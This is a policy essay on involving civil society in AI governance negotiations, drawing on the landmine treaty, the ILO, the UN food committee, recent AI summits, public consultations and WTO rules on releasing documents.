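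Much of this demand is not sustained, as about 65% of the admitted organisations attend only one session, according to research that the secretariat cites. A new forum could avoid some of the crowding by deciding how many people can speak in a day before deciding how many badges to issue. It should also publish its formula for allocating them. Demand Climate Justice's *Arrangements of Intergovernmental Meetings (AIM)* (2025) complains that the climate secretariat's allocation of badges is opaque, which makes it hard for constituencies to plan.

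The Committee on World Food Security, a UN committee in Rome, has gone further in choosing whose organisations speak. It lets civil society help draft its policy recommendations, although governments decide where there is no consensus. The groups take part through the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM), which dates from 2010. CSIPM (2023) lists 11 constituencies, including landless people, fishers, herders and farm workers, with NGOs as just one of them. The mechanism gives priority to organisations run by affected people, on the grounds that those people hold the rights at stake.

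The constituency system of the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM) is the best available answer to the charge that professional charities speak for people who never asked them to. An AI equivalent might have constituencies for content moderators, artists, and people whose welfare payments depend on an algorithm, with policy institutes as one constituency among many. CSIPM already took part in the 2026 forum on AI and data held by the UN Committee on World Food Security. But governments give up less control under this system than it seems, because the committee only makes recommendations. They would probably allow less outside influence over a binding text.

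### NGO members on government delegations

The treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines is the favourite example of campaigners who want to sit with negotiators. It began in October 1996, when Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return within about a year to sign a ban. He had not warned the governments in the room, according to ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines supported him at once. The campaign was a coalition that grew to over 1,200 organisations in 80 countries, according to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*.

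Governments negotiated the final text of the mine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997. Peace Magazine counted more than 89 participating states and another 31 that only observed. The campaign also had observer status, so its representatives could hear the negotiation and comment on it. Some NGO members negotiated for governments. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, found that at least four countries had one on their delegation: Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands. Some of these people worked on the article about international help, which says that states in a position to do so "shall" assist mine victims. This is stronger than the preamble, in which states only wish to do their utmost.

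The campaign wanted a tight numerical limit on the mines that armies may keep for training, but the treaty has none.

The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, though the chairman never called a vote. The United States joined late and wanted, among other things, an exception for Korea and a right to withdraw if attacked. African countries, many of them heavily mined, made up about a third of the participants and rejected these demands, which was enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. The United States then left.

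China, Russia and India were never full participants. The Arms Control Association, an American research organisation, estimated that the likely non-signatories accounted for at least half of the world's past activity involving anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and 162 had accepted it by its twentieth anniversary, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017). The absence of the big military powers still matters. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave.

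The strict text and the majority rule kept the great military powers out. Campaigners liked both, but their presence did not drive those powers away. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text for the Americans would not have changed this. According to Arms Control Association coverage from before the Oslo talks, the United States had earlier preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because Russia and China belonged to it. That body works by consensus, so either country could have blocked a ban there.

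A landmine ban can do a lot of good without the countries that have the largest armies, since every country that joins destroys its own stock and clears its own minefields, but a limit on the most capable AI systems needs the United States and China. AI safety negotiators can therefore copy the observer seats and NGO advisers from the landmine talks, but if they also copy the majority rule, they risk an agreement among countries that have few such systems to limit.

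Putting NGO members on a government delegation also has drawbacks. The government chooses them and will tend to pick people it gets on with. They have to follow its instructions and keep its secrets, so they may be unable to tell their own members what is happening. But this is the only form of close access that a government can grant without anyone else's agreement. It can work even when other governments exclude NGOs from the talks, as negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention did when they moved the drafting into a group for governments only.

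### Votes for workers and employers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the UN agency that sets labour standards. It is one of the few international bodies in which non-government delegates vote on treaties. Under its constitution, each member country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against her own government.

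A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments hold half the votes, and employers and workers together hold the other half. Even if all the delegates on one side agree, they still need a third of the other side's votes.

The constitution also requires the government to nominate the workers' delegate in agreement with the country's most representative workers' organisations, if such organisations exist. The same rule applies to the employers' delegate. Others can challenge a nomination, and the conference can refuse to admit the delegate by a two-thirds vote.

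Governments can accept this because the vote decides only the text, and no employer or union can make a country ratify it. But groups with votes can also obstruct. In 2012 the employers disputed whether an existing convention protected the right to strike. They would not agree on the list of countries whose conduct a conference committee was to examine, so the committee examined none that year.

A more basic problem with copying the ILO for AI is that nobody could say which organisation is the most representative of the people affected, so it is hard to see who should get the votes. In a factory, the two sides are fairly clearly workers and employers, and both had large organisations by 1919. Even in the ILO, the many informal workers who belong to no union have a weak voice. The ILO's rule for checking a representative's mandate is easier to borrow than its voting system, and would also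 be useful for allocating speaking places.

### What the AI summits have offered

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers. They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

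The letter also complains that the summit's agenda concentrated on speculative risks from future systems while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. More invitations would not have satisfied signatories who thought the meeting was about the wrong thing. Cantwell-Corn notes in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the coordinating groups had a platform, but at a separate event in London the day before the summit.

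Bletchley's reputation among such critics has improved. A commentary in Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit* is sympathetic to the letter but credits Bletchley with coming closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments, and with bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. This is one writer's opinion, but it fits the suspicion that a few critics can achieve more in a small meeting than thousands can at a large exhibition.

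For the Paris summit, the French hosts set up a steering committee and working groups that included civil society. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bodies varied in influence and that access to the main summit was restricted.

India opened its summit much more widely. IndiaAI published a government call for non-profit groups and others to propose official pre-summit events. The government also set up working groups, accepted civil society sessions into the main programme and let the public register. But civil society could not attend on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, with heads of state and technology executives in the hall. Hickok and colleagues call this general pattern a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite groups to speak on panels but keep them away from the agenda and the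 decisions. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, says hosts have consistently kept the second day of these summits for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants.

The best-known figures on New Delhi come from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), written by the group's founding director and published the day before the summit opened, analysed the 793 public events in the programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them (roughly 317), and companies and industry associations about 35% (roughly 278), which left some 198 for everyone else.

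Gupta does not break down the remaining quarter, which presumably includes sessions run by universities and international organisations. Civil society therefore ran at most 198 sessions, and probably well below that number. The percentages also cover who organised sessions, not who spoke at them, and a ministry can invite a critic to speak.

His point about the structure of the programme is stronger than the percentages. Company heads had a CEO Roundtable and political leaders had a Leaders' Plenary, but labour leaders and human rights groups had no meeting of similar standing. Even if campaigners had organised half of the 793 events, they would still have been excluded on the day the leaders came.

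### Dates, visas and the last slot on Friday

Scheduling and room choices can exclude people without any formal rule. On a panel at the New Delhi summit, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that this was the summit's only all-women panel, and that the organisers had put it in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

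Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that several speakers said they learned the time and place of their events too late, and that several panels went ahead with someone missing. A campaigner who needs a visa and a cheap flight often cannot cope with such late notice, though a company with an office in Delhi can. Gupta reported hotel rooms at up to $6,000 a night.

The Global Network Initiative, a human rights body whose members include technology companies, and a centre at National Law University Delhi ran a project that paid to bring nearly 50 academics and civil society experts, mostly from poorer countries, to the India AI Impact Summit. The initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026) describes two days of events, one with close to 300 people and another, officially recognised by the summit, with over 400.

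The money got people to Delhi but did not give them a part in the decisions. Hickok and her three co-authors, who work for the two bodies that ran the project, conclude that the summit did little to connect civil society's discussions with its main outcomes. Their verdict is more believable because they had every reason to present the project as a success.

The hosts in Geneva could deal with much of this cheaply by checking the dates against religious calendars, issuing visa letters months ahead, and paying for flights in advance so that nobody has to wait for reimbursement. Giving some applicants priority in admission can also help. Before the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, the secretariat prioritised applications from the host's region and from underrepresented regions, and the share of accredited organisations based in Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 7% to 13% in a year.

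### Unelected groups and company seats

Governments that want to keep NGOs out often argue that nobody elected these groups. Perez-Esteve reports that WTO members ask whom NGOs answer to, and that developing countries fear NGOs from rich countries would use any new rights to push rich countries' interests. Judging by the climate figures, this fear seems well founded.

The argument is strong against giving such groups a vote but much weaker against letting them speak. A content moderator who describes what a safety filter misses does not need a mandate, because delegates can check whether she is right. Governments also do not always pass on their citizens' views, least of all the views of minorities they mistreat. *Why the World Trade Organization Needs Environmental NGOs* makes the related argument that outside groups improve decisions by providing competition for governments' views.

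Speaking *on behalf of* people is a bigger claim, and an organiser can ask for evidence of it, such as how many members the organisation has, who pays for it, and how it arrived at its position. A policy institute with no members may be worth hearing as an expert, but it should not take a place meant for workers.

Companies raise the opposite problem, since they seldom lack access. They can also enter as civil society, which many forums define loosely. The WTO counts business associations as NGOs, and business has one of the nine constituencies in the climate talks. Demand Climate Justice objects to observers who represent polluters. According to its *SB64 Intervention* (2026), the climate talks took about thirty years to hold an open dialogue that covered conflicts of interest, which they did in June 2026. Companies have gained more access in AI governance. Gupta told DW that the New Delhi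 format treated global technology companies "as equals to national governments".

Shutting AI companies out of safety negotiations would be a mistake, because they hold the models and know most about how to test them. They should attend as companies, with a separate quota so that an industry association cannot take a badge meant for a charity. Every observer should publicly declare its funding, even friendly organisations, including those that pay for other people's travel. Delegates can then question the companies about what is technically possible and ask them to leave before bargaining over limits begins.

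Some campaigners doubt that attending is worthwhile. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes the summits as largely irrelevant to binding protection of rights, and calls for public participation that has real influence over the technology. A group that attends lends the meeting some of its credibility, so it can reasonably ask what it will be able to change before agreeing to go.

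## Consulting the public before the text is drafted

Most people affected by an AI agreement will never apply to attend the summit, but a consultation can reach some of them. The organisers put questions to the public or to interested organisations and pass the answers to the drafters. Governments rarely object, partly because the drafters don't have to use the answers.

Whether the answers can change an agreement depends on six things:

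- the question
- the date, relative to the drafting
- how respondents are found
- how somebody turns thousands of answers into a few proposals
- whether each main proposal gets a published reply
- who carries the accepted proposals into the text

The consultation for the 2025 Paris summit is the best case to study because its organisers published so much about it. They were much better at collecting and sorting ideas than at getting them into an agreement.

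### What Paris asked, and when

Five bodies ran the consultation: the civic technology company Make.org, the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute in Paris, France's national digital council, and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. In one strand, anyone could go online to answer a single question or vote on other people's answers. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), named after that question, records 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes between 16 September and 4 November 2024. Meanwhile, in the other strand, The Future Society collected detailed recommendations from more than 200 experts and organisations on five continents, including universities, charities and unions.

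An open question like this is good for finding out what worries people. It is much less useful to someone drafting a clause, who has to choose between options that each have drawbacks. It also assumes that AI development will go ahead and can serve the public good, which some protesters dispute. For the hypothetical treaty clause on inspecting new models before release, a better question would be "What could inspectors not find out in 30 days?"

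The organisers presented both sets of results at a conference in Paris on 9 December 2024, nine weeks before the summit. That left time to change a declaration but much less time to change the agenda, because the summit working groups that were to receive the results already existed.

### Who answered

The public strand was open to anyone, so the participants selected themselves. According to Make.org's results page, people aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population. Those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% of the votes and make up 29% of the population.

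That comparison measures the voters against the French population. The organisers' joint statement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, describes contributions from around the globe, but the comparison cannot show whether the voters resembled people anywhere outside France.

Giving younger voters' answers more weight would correct the age gap, but people who spend an evening voting on AI policy probably also care more about it than their neighbours do. Weighting by census data can't correct for that difference, because the census doesn't record interest in AI policy.

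### From 575 proposals to 15 popular ideas

Participants submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org validated 502. It classed a proposal as consensus if more than 60% of voters were in favour, and as controversial if support was lower and more than 15% were against. To exclude borderline cases, it then kept only consensus proposals with over 63% in favour, and controversial ones with under 55% in favour and over 20% against. Grouping similar proposals produced 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

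These were the groups with the most agreement on the results page:

| Idea | Agree |
|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society | 86% |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance of AI | 85% |
| Leverage AI to safeguard democracies | 84% |
| Strengthen legal frameworks to better regulate AI usage | 81% |

Few people seem likely to vote against most of these proposals. A consensus filter favours proposals vague enough that nobody has to give anything up, and the drafters learn little from a large majority for such a proposal.

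The filter also hid support for ending the use of AI, which fourteen proposals called for. On one, which would ban AI outright, 44% of voters agreed and 38% disagreed; on another the split was 49% to 39%. Under Make.org's rules these proposals counted as controversial, so they are absent from the priorities that the organisers sent on. The votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks. If they had been spread evenly, each proposal would have received about 240, and a lead of six points could easily be chance. Still, the hosts would have learned that a substantial bloc rejected the premise of the question. Anyone can work this out only because Make.org published its thresholds and the divided votes, and other organisers should do the same.

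Three days before the summit, at a public meeting transcribed in Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, Make.org's president, Axel Dauchez, said participants were fairly open to AI in public services, even for medical diagnosis, but wanted humans to make the decisions with AI's help. This finding came from a closer reading of the answers and is the most usable one, since a drafter can turn it into a clause.

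At the same meeting another organiser, Constance Bommelaer de Leusse, observed that citizens and experts agreed on most things, and took this as a sign that citizens have good instincts. But if agreeing with the experts is what shows the public to be right, there was little need to consult it, because a drafter could have learned everything except the disagreements from the experts alone.

### What the summit did with the answers

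The organisers combined the two strands into five priorities, each with specific requests: global governance that includes civil society, shared safety standards, AI education, environmental sustainability, and AI for public benefit. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the thousands who took part and said she was glad they were calling for action, because action was the summit's aim. Her statement did not respond to any particular proposal.

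Some of the requests were similar to what the summit produced. The consultation asked for a leaderboard of AI models' environmental performance, a task force on disruption to jobs, and an "AI Commons" for public-interest projects. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) reports that the summit launched an energy leaderboard, observatories on AI and work, and a foundation called Current AI.

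A later count found that 55% of the recommendations had been acted on. The figure means little without the list of recommendations and the rule for scoring partial success. The environmental request, for instance, covered both a leaderboard and mandatory efficiency standards, so launching the leaderboard alone could score one, a half or zero. An unweighted count would also treat a new website as equal to a binding limit on dangerous systems. And a match between a recommendation and a government's action does not prove influence, because the government may already have been planning what participants asked for.

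Most of the demands that failed would have imposed binding obligations. At an official side event during the summit, 61 participants listed what was still missing. The organisers condensed their answers into ten priorities, which 44 civil society organisations then ranked, with ten points for first place and one for last. Legally binding "red lines", meaning bans on certain systems, came first with an average of 7.25 points. Independent audits, with penalties for companies that break their safety commitments, came second with 6.52. Holding more high-level AI summits came last with 3.16. Jeanmaire and her co-authors acknowledge that 44 organisations cannot represent civil society as a whole, but the result is consistent with CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, which describes many civil society groups as extremely disappointed with the final declaration.

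OpenMined's proposals show that the process broke down after the consultation's report. Its *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* credits the non-profit's submission with inspiring four of the recommended results, including international auditing standards and a report card on companies' promises. The proposals therefore got through the analysis and into the report, but in February, audits and checks on company promises were second on the list of things the summit had not delivered.

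A published reply would at least have shown why. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory assembly, offers a model. Its *Retours des rapporteurs sur les propositions issues des journées délibératives* explains how the council used participants' proposals from two days of discussion in February 2026 in a resolution it later adopted. A summit host has less control because other governments can strike out anything, but it can still state whether it included each main proposal in its own draft and, if not, why.

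### Four other ways to consult

The Paris method was a mass vote on short ideas, with an expert survey alongside. Other organisers have made quite different choices.

| Consultation | Who took part | What they worked on | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue on AI, 2026 | Over 1,500 written submissions | Fixed list of themes, short open questions | Fed a co-chairs' summary, which binds nobody |
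| EU on investment arbitration, 2014 | 149,399 replies | 13 questions about a model text | EU replaced its proposal |
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lottery | Briefings, then their own declaration | No clear effect on the climate talks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–25 | About 1,000 participants, 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Three successive drafts | Comments changed the wording throughout |

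### The UN's written submissions

The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance consulted for six months before its first meeting in July 2026. The form, as completed by OECD (2026), allowed respondents to choose up to four priorities from a list of themes the General Assembly had already set, and to write up to 300 words on what would make the Dialogue a success. The word limit is understandable, since 1,500 answers of that length come to 450,000 words. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked in its answer for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, wanted the Dialogue to draw on the public's desire to be included.

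According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. This is a much better spread than at the climate talks, which people have to travel to attend.

The UN analysed the answers by type of respondent. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and access to AI, while most other groups put safety first. If the UN had pooled all the submissions, the largest group would have outweighed the governments, and readers would have concluded that the world agreed on safety. Only governments can conclude an agreement, so anyone who wants one on safety has to offer something on capacity as well.

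CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists capacity and infrastructure, the governments' priority, among the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary. Safety had its own place in the programme, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the submissions. More than 500 submissions also asked for the process to continue after July, but the General Assembly had already scheduled a second meeting.

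The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the UN put every submission online, along with an analysis. This lets a group check whether the organisers received its argument, but not what they thought of it.

### 150,000 replies about investment arbitration

In 2014 the European Commission was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. One planned chapter would have let foreign investors sue governments before private arbitrators instead of national courts. After growing public opposition, the Commission paused talks on that chapter and held an online consultation from March to July.

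About 145,000 of the 149,399 replies (97%) came through campaign groups' websites, which supplied answers for people to send. Roughly 3,000 individuals and 450 organisations wrote their own. Nearly four-fifths of all replies came from Britain, Austria and Germany.

The 97% figure describes only the people whom the campaigns reached, so it does not show that 97% of Europeans oppose arbitration. The campaign replies should not be dismissed as spam, however, because they came from real people and showed how much organised opposition a treaty would meet in parliaments. The negotiators of the anti-counterfeiting treaty missed that kind of warning. The Commission reported the campaign replies separately and analysed the detailed submissions question by question, which seems about right.

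The Commission had asked how to improve investor arbitration, but most respondents wanted none at all, and many were angry about the questions. In January 2015 the Commission published a report that named four problems to work on, including governments' right to regulate and the lack of an appeal. In November it proposed replacing the old system with a permanent investment court that would have publicly appointed judges and an appeal tribunal. The European Parliament had demanded a replacement in July, so the consultation was only part of the reason for the change. The proposal met some of the critics' demands but would still have given investors a special court. The talks with the United States then stalled, and the chapter never took effect.

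In the same episode, the Commission consulted too late. The model text in the consultation came from the EU's agreement with Canada, which negotiators finished in August 2014, a few weeks after the consultation closed and five months before the Commission reported on the consultation. The agreement still contained the old form of arbitration, so in early 2016 the two sides had to reopen the chapter, officially as part of the legal revision, to replace it with the new court. Canada agreed, but a partner that had made concessions elsewhere in return for the original chapter could have refused or asked for new concessions.

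### Choosing participants by lottery

A *citizens' assembly* avoids self-selection by inviting people at random, then choosing among those willing so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the problem over days or weeks, and write recommendations. A report considered by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe argues that such assemblies also give politicians some idea of how to reconcile conflicting interests. A poll or a mass vote cannot do that, because the participants don't have to persuade each other.

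The most ambitious attempt to consult the public worldwide was the Global Assembly, which campaigners and researchers organised for the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations recruited several candidates near each one. From these candidates, the organisers drew 100 members, balanced by sex, age, education and views on climate change. The members met online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and were paid for their time.

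The assembly recruited members far more effectively than any open call, but it had almost no effect on the negotiations. Its members presented a declaration at the start of the Glasgow conference, but no government had promised to answer it, and the national delegations had arrived with their instructions. The assembly continued until December, a month after the conference had ended.

A hundred people also cannot statistically represent the world. If 60 of them favour a measure, the margin of error is about ten points either way, before allowing for those who declined to take part. An assembly's vote count is therefore less valuable than the reasons its members give.

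Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit, has already had a citizens' assembly on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people. Switzerland has also joined an international coalition that, according to Democracy Without Borders, planned to involve 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues argue that funders should pay for institutions that would link local assemblies to global talks. Glasgow lacked this link, though creating one requires commitment from governments more than money.

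### Drafting in rounds

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. To write the code, the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the opening session in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and published the final version in July 2025, more than two months late.

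In this process, respondents commented on actual wording and could see in the next draft whether it had changed. No other method in the table lets people check the effect of their comments nearly as well. This method suits technical questions, such as what a company should record about a safety test, and would suit much of an AI safety treaty.

It also favours people who can read a long legal draft within a couple of weeks, and do so three times. Campaigners complained that the large AI companies had separate meetings with the chairs. Rights groups protested when the third draft made it optional for companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, which an early list had required. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Not all the companies were satisfied either. Most of the leading ones signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

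Rounds of drafting therefore made participation more effective but not more equal. A host could reduce the imbalance by paying small organisations to comment, giving them more time to do so, and publishing notes of every meeting between the drafters and a company.

### Fake and machine-written submissions

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. Investigators for New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that generated about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used simple software to send 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

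Most of those comments were easy to spot as copies, but language models can write a different comment each time. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model, GPT-2, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for poorer people. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. Today's models write far better, and an AI agent can fill in the form too.

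An organiser can defend a consultation in several ways, none of them complete:

- Contact a random sample of respondents and ask whether they wrote. If 30 out of 200 deny it, about 15% of the submissions are probably fake.
- Group near-identical replies and report them separately, as the Commission did. This catches campaigns but no longer catches a competent machine.
- Judge arguments by their evidence and announce in advance that the number of submissions will not count. Flooding the consultation then gains much less.
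- Before a submission changes the text, call its author and ask a follow-up question.
- Use a lottery, not an open form, to measure what the public thinks.

Demanding identity documents from everyone would stop more fake submissions, but it would also deter people such as a content moderator bound by a non-disclosure agreement or a critic of an authoritarian government. A trusted organisation could check their identities and withhold their names. Banning AI assistance would also be a mistake, because AI helps people who have something to report but write English badly.

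Organisers will also use AI to read the submissions, and they need to check its output. For a French government consultation on digital technology and AI in 2026, the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique had people recheck the wording and grouping of the themes. Organisers can also send respondents the summary of their own argument and let them correct it.

### Dates for Geneva

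The Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027, so its hosts still have time to consult the public before the text is settled. They could publish an outline in January with the open choices marked, and take submissions until the end of February while a citizens' assembly works on two or three of the same choices. In April they could publish the first draft with a reply to each main proposal, then take comments on the changed passages in May. If that is too much for a small secretariat, it would be better to ask about three clauses and answer properly than to ask about everything.

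## Publishing draft texts, positions and records

People could comment usefully on the EU's code of practice for AI because its chairs published three drafts. Most international negotiators publish less, and later. They usually fear that outsiders will attack an unfinished compromise. How justified that fear is depends on the document.

| Document | What early release gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
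| Agenda | Groups can tell whether the meeting concerns them and object to what is missing | Very little |
| Participant list | Outsiders can spot who is absent while the host can still invite them | Some guests may face harassment |
| Contacts with lobbyists | Journalists can compare companies' access with everyone else's | Staff time; some contacts move to private phone calls |
| Opening positions | Experts can find mistakes, and voters learn what their government wants | Later concessions look like defeats |
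| Draft text | People can comment on the wording | Opponents may campaign against a clause that was going to disappear anyway |
| Minutes | Absent delegations can check what others said | Speakers become guarded |
| Final text, before signature | Parliaments and the press can read what ministers are about to sign | A few weeks in which the deal can unravel |

Opening positions are the hardest case for publication. In the invented treaty on inspecting AI models, country A's legislature would accept up to 45 days of inspection. If A publicly demands 10 days and then settles for 40, its companies will complain that it gave away 30 days, even though the legislature would accept 40. If A keeps its demand private, it can present 40 days as a success. *International Bureaucrats under the Spotlight* (Park and Kim, 2023) cites earlier research which found that openness during a negotiation can leave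 officials less room to compromise. It also cites work on the opposite problem, that governments use secrecy to hide how badly they are doing.

Minutes carry a different risk, which is that someone may use them later. *Doha and after* (Ostry, 2002) mentions a report by the WTO's committee on trade and environment that appeared in a dispute ruling, which predictably discouraged discussion.

### The two-month rule at the WTO

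*Derestriction* is the public release of an official document that was at first confidential. In 1980, a committee of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, agreed to follow customary practice, under which working documents and minutes "would never be derestricted" (GATT, *Derestriction of Documents*). The secretariat could propose other papers for release once a year, but a single delegation could object. Hardly anyone outside complained because, as Marceau and Pedersen (1999) point out in *Is the WTO Open and Transparent?*, very few people knew that the GATT existed.

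The WTO adopted somewhat more open rules in 1996, but restricted documents still typically took about six months to come out. On 14 May 2002 the WTO (2002) reversed the presumption. All official documents are now public unless one of these exceptions applies:

- A government can submit its own paper as restricted. The paper becomes public once the relevant WTO body has first considered it, or after 60 days if that is sooner. The government can extend the restriction by 30 days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions.
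- A WTO body can ask the secretariat to issue a paper as restricted. That paper comes out after 60 days, or after 90 if a member asks for more time.
- Minutes come out 45 days after the secretariat circulates them, which it normally does within three weeks of the meeting. The public therefore waits about nine weeks.
- Papers about a country's application to join stay closed until the working party on its entry adopts its report. A similar rule covers changes to countries' market-opening commitments.

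Under the rule, a government's paper becomes public unless the government asks again every month to keep it closed, whereas under the old GATT practice the advocates of openness had to win everyone's agreement. Four years later, WTO's *Derestriction of Official GATT 1947 Documents* (2006) ordered the release of every restricted official GATT paper on a single day.

Perez-Esteve, the WTO official who described the rules on campaign groups, counts the 2002 decision among the improvements that followed Seattle. She says it made more documents public at once and cut the wait for the others from about six months to two. She adds that governments also benefited, especially poor ones with no office in Geneva, which can now follow the WTO's work online.

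Park and Kim trace this reform to an American proposal in 1998, before the Seattle protests. Canada and Mexico followed with their own proposals, and Canada put forward further ideas in October 2000. The protests may have helped the proposal pass, but it still took four years.

Ostry, a trade specialist at the University of Toronto, gave a much bleaker account in September 2002. She wrote that members had held some "desultory" discussion of transparency after Seattle, but that many countries, "especially southern" ones, strongly opposed even discussing it, and the subject was dropped. She did not mention the decision the same members had made four months earlier.

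Both accounts can be right, because they concern reforms of different sizes. Ostry wanted more opportunity for outside groups to take part and more governments to share in running the organisation, which would have changed who had influence. The document rule probably passed because it required much less of governments. None had to meet with a campaign group, and each kept control over its own papers.

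Southern countries objected that rich countries' campaign groups wanted "two bites of the apple", lobbying first at home and then again in Geneva. Ostry thinks the complaint deserves discussion but asks whether it is realistic to offer no bite at all. Some countries still had this worry in June 2023, when, according to Third World Network, South Africa wanted the text in talks on reforming WTO disputes to record their concerns that public access to proceedings and documents could lead to undue influence. The objection is much weaker against publishing documents than against letting NGOs into the room, because a small ministry in Lusaka can read a published document as easily as a lobbyist in Washington can.

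There is some evidence that the 2002 rule changed behaviour. Park and Kim examined all 5,500 documents of the WTO's council on intellectual property from 1995 to 2019 and confirmed that the average wait for release fell. The published version of their study, *International bureaucrats under transparency* (2025), finds that the secretariat became more likely to report on topics that divided the members, and that newspapers covered the council more. Park and Kim suggest that officials who can reach the public have less need to avoid controversy. But the argument over patents and AIDS medicines was at its height in the same years, and would have produced divisive topics and headlines under any publication rule.

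### What the public could read before Yaoundé

The 2002 decision provided for a review "at an appropriate time". In July 2023 nine WTO members, including the EU, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, proposed revisions. Because the EU's 27 states are also individual members, the sponsors made up 36 of the 164 members, but they included no African country, India or China. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement of Canada* (2023) describes the proposals as "tweaks" that would leave each government free to restrict its own papers. In it, Canada also concedes that the WTO is much less transparent than other international organisations, and defends informal talks on another subject because they let delegates speak freely. These positions are consistent, since a government can want quick access to records and still prefer to negotiate in private.

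Preparations for the WTO's March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, exposed a larger gap in the rules. Members were negotiating a plan to reform the organisation, and the facilitator, Norway's ambassador Petter Ølberg, shared a draft with them before a meeting on 3 February. The WTO published a summary of the draft's main headings, so the public learned that the plan covered decision-making, development and fair competition, but not what it proposed.

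In early March, Ølberg circulated a 12-page restricted report with a draft statement for ministers to endorse. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that several delegations complained this was the only written account of the consultations. The report attributed views to "some members" and "others", and nobody could check it against an independent record. Kanth writes for a newsletter sympathetic to developing countries, and his sources are anonymous, but the complaint is about the document's form and does not depend on their motives.

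The report was in the JOB series of papers, which the 2002 decision does not cover, so there was no deadline for releasing it. Even under the 60-day limit for secretariat papers, it would not have been released until early May, about five weeks after the ministers had gone home.

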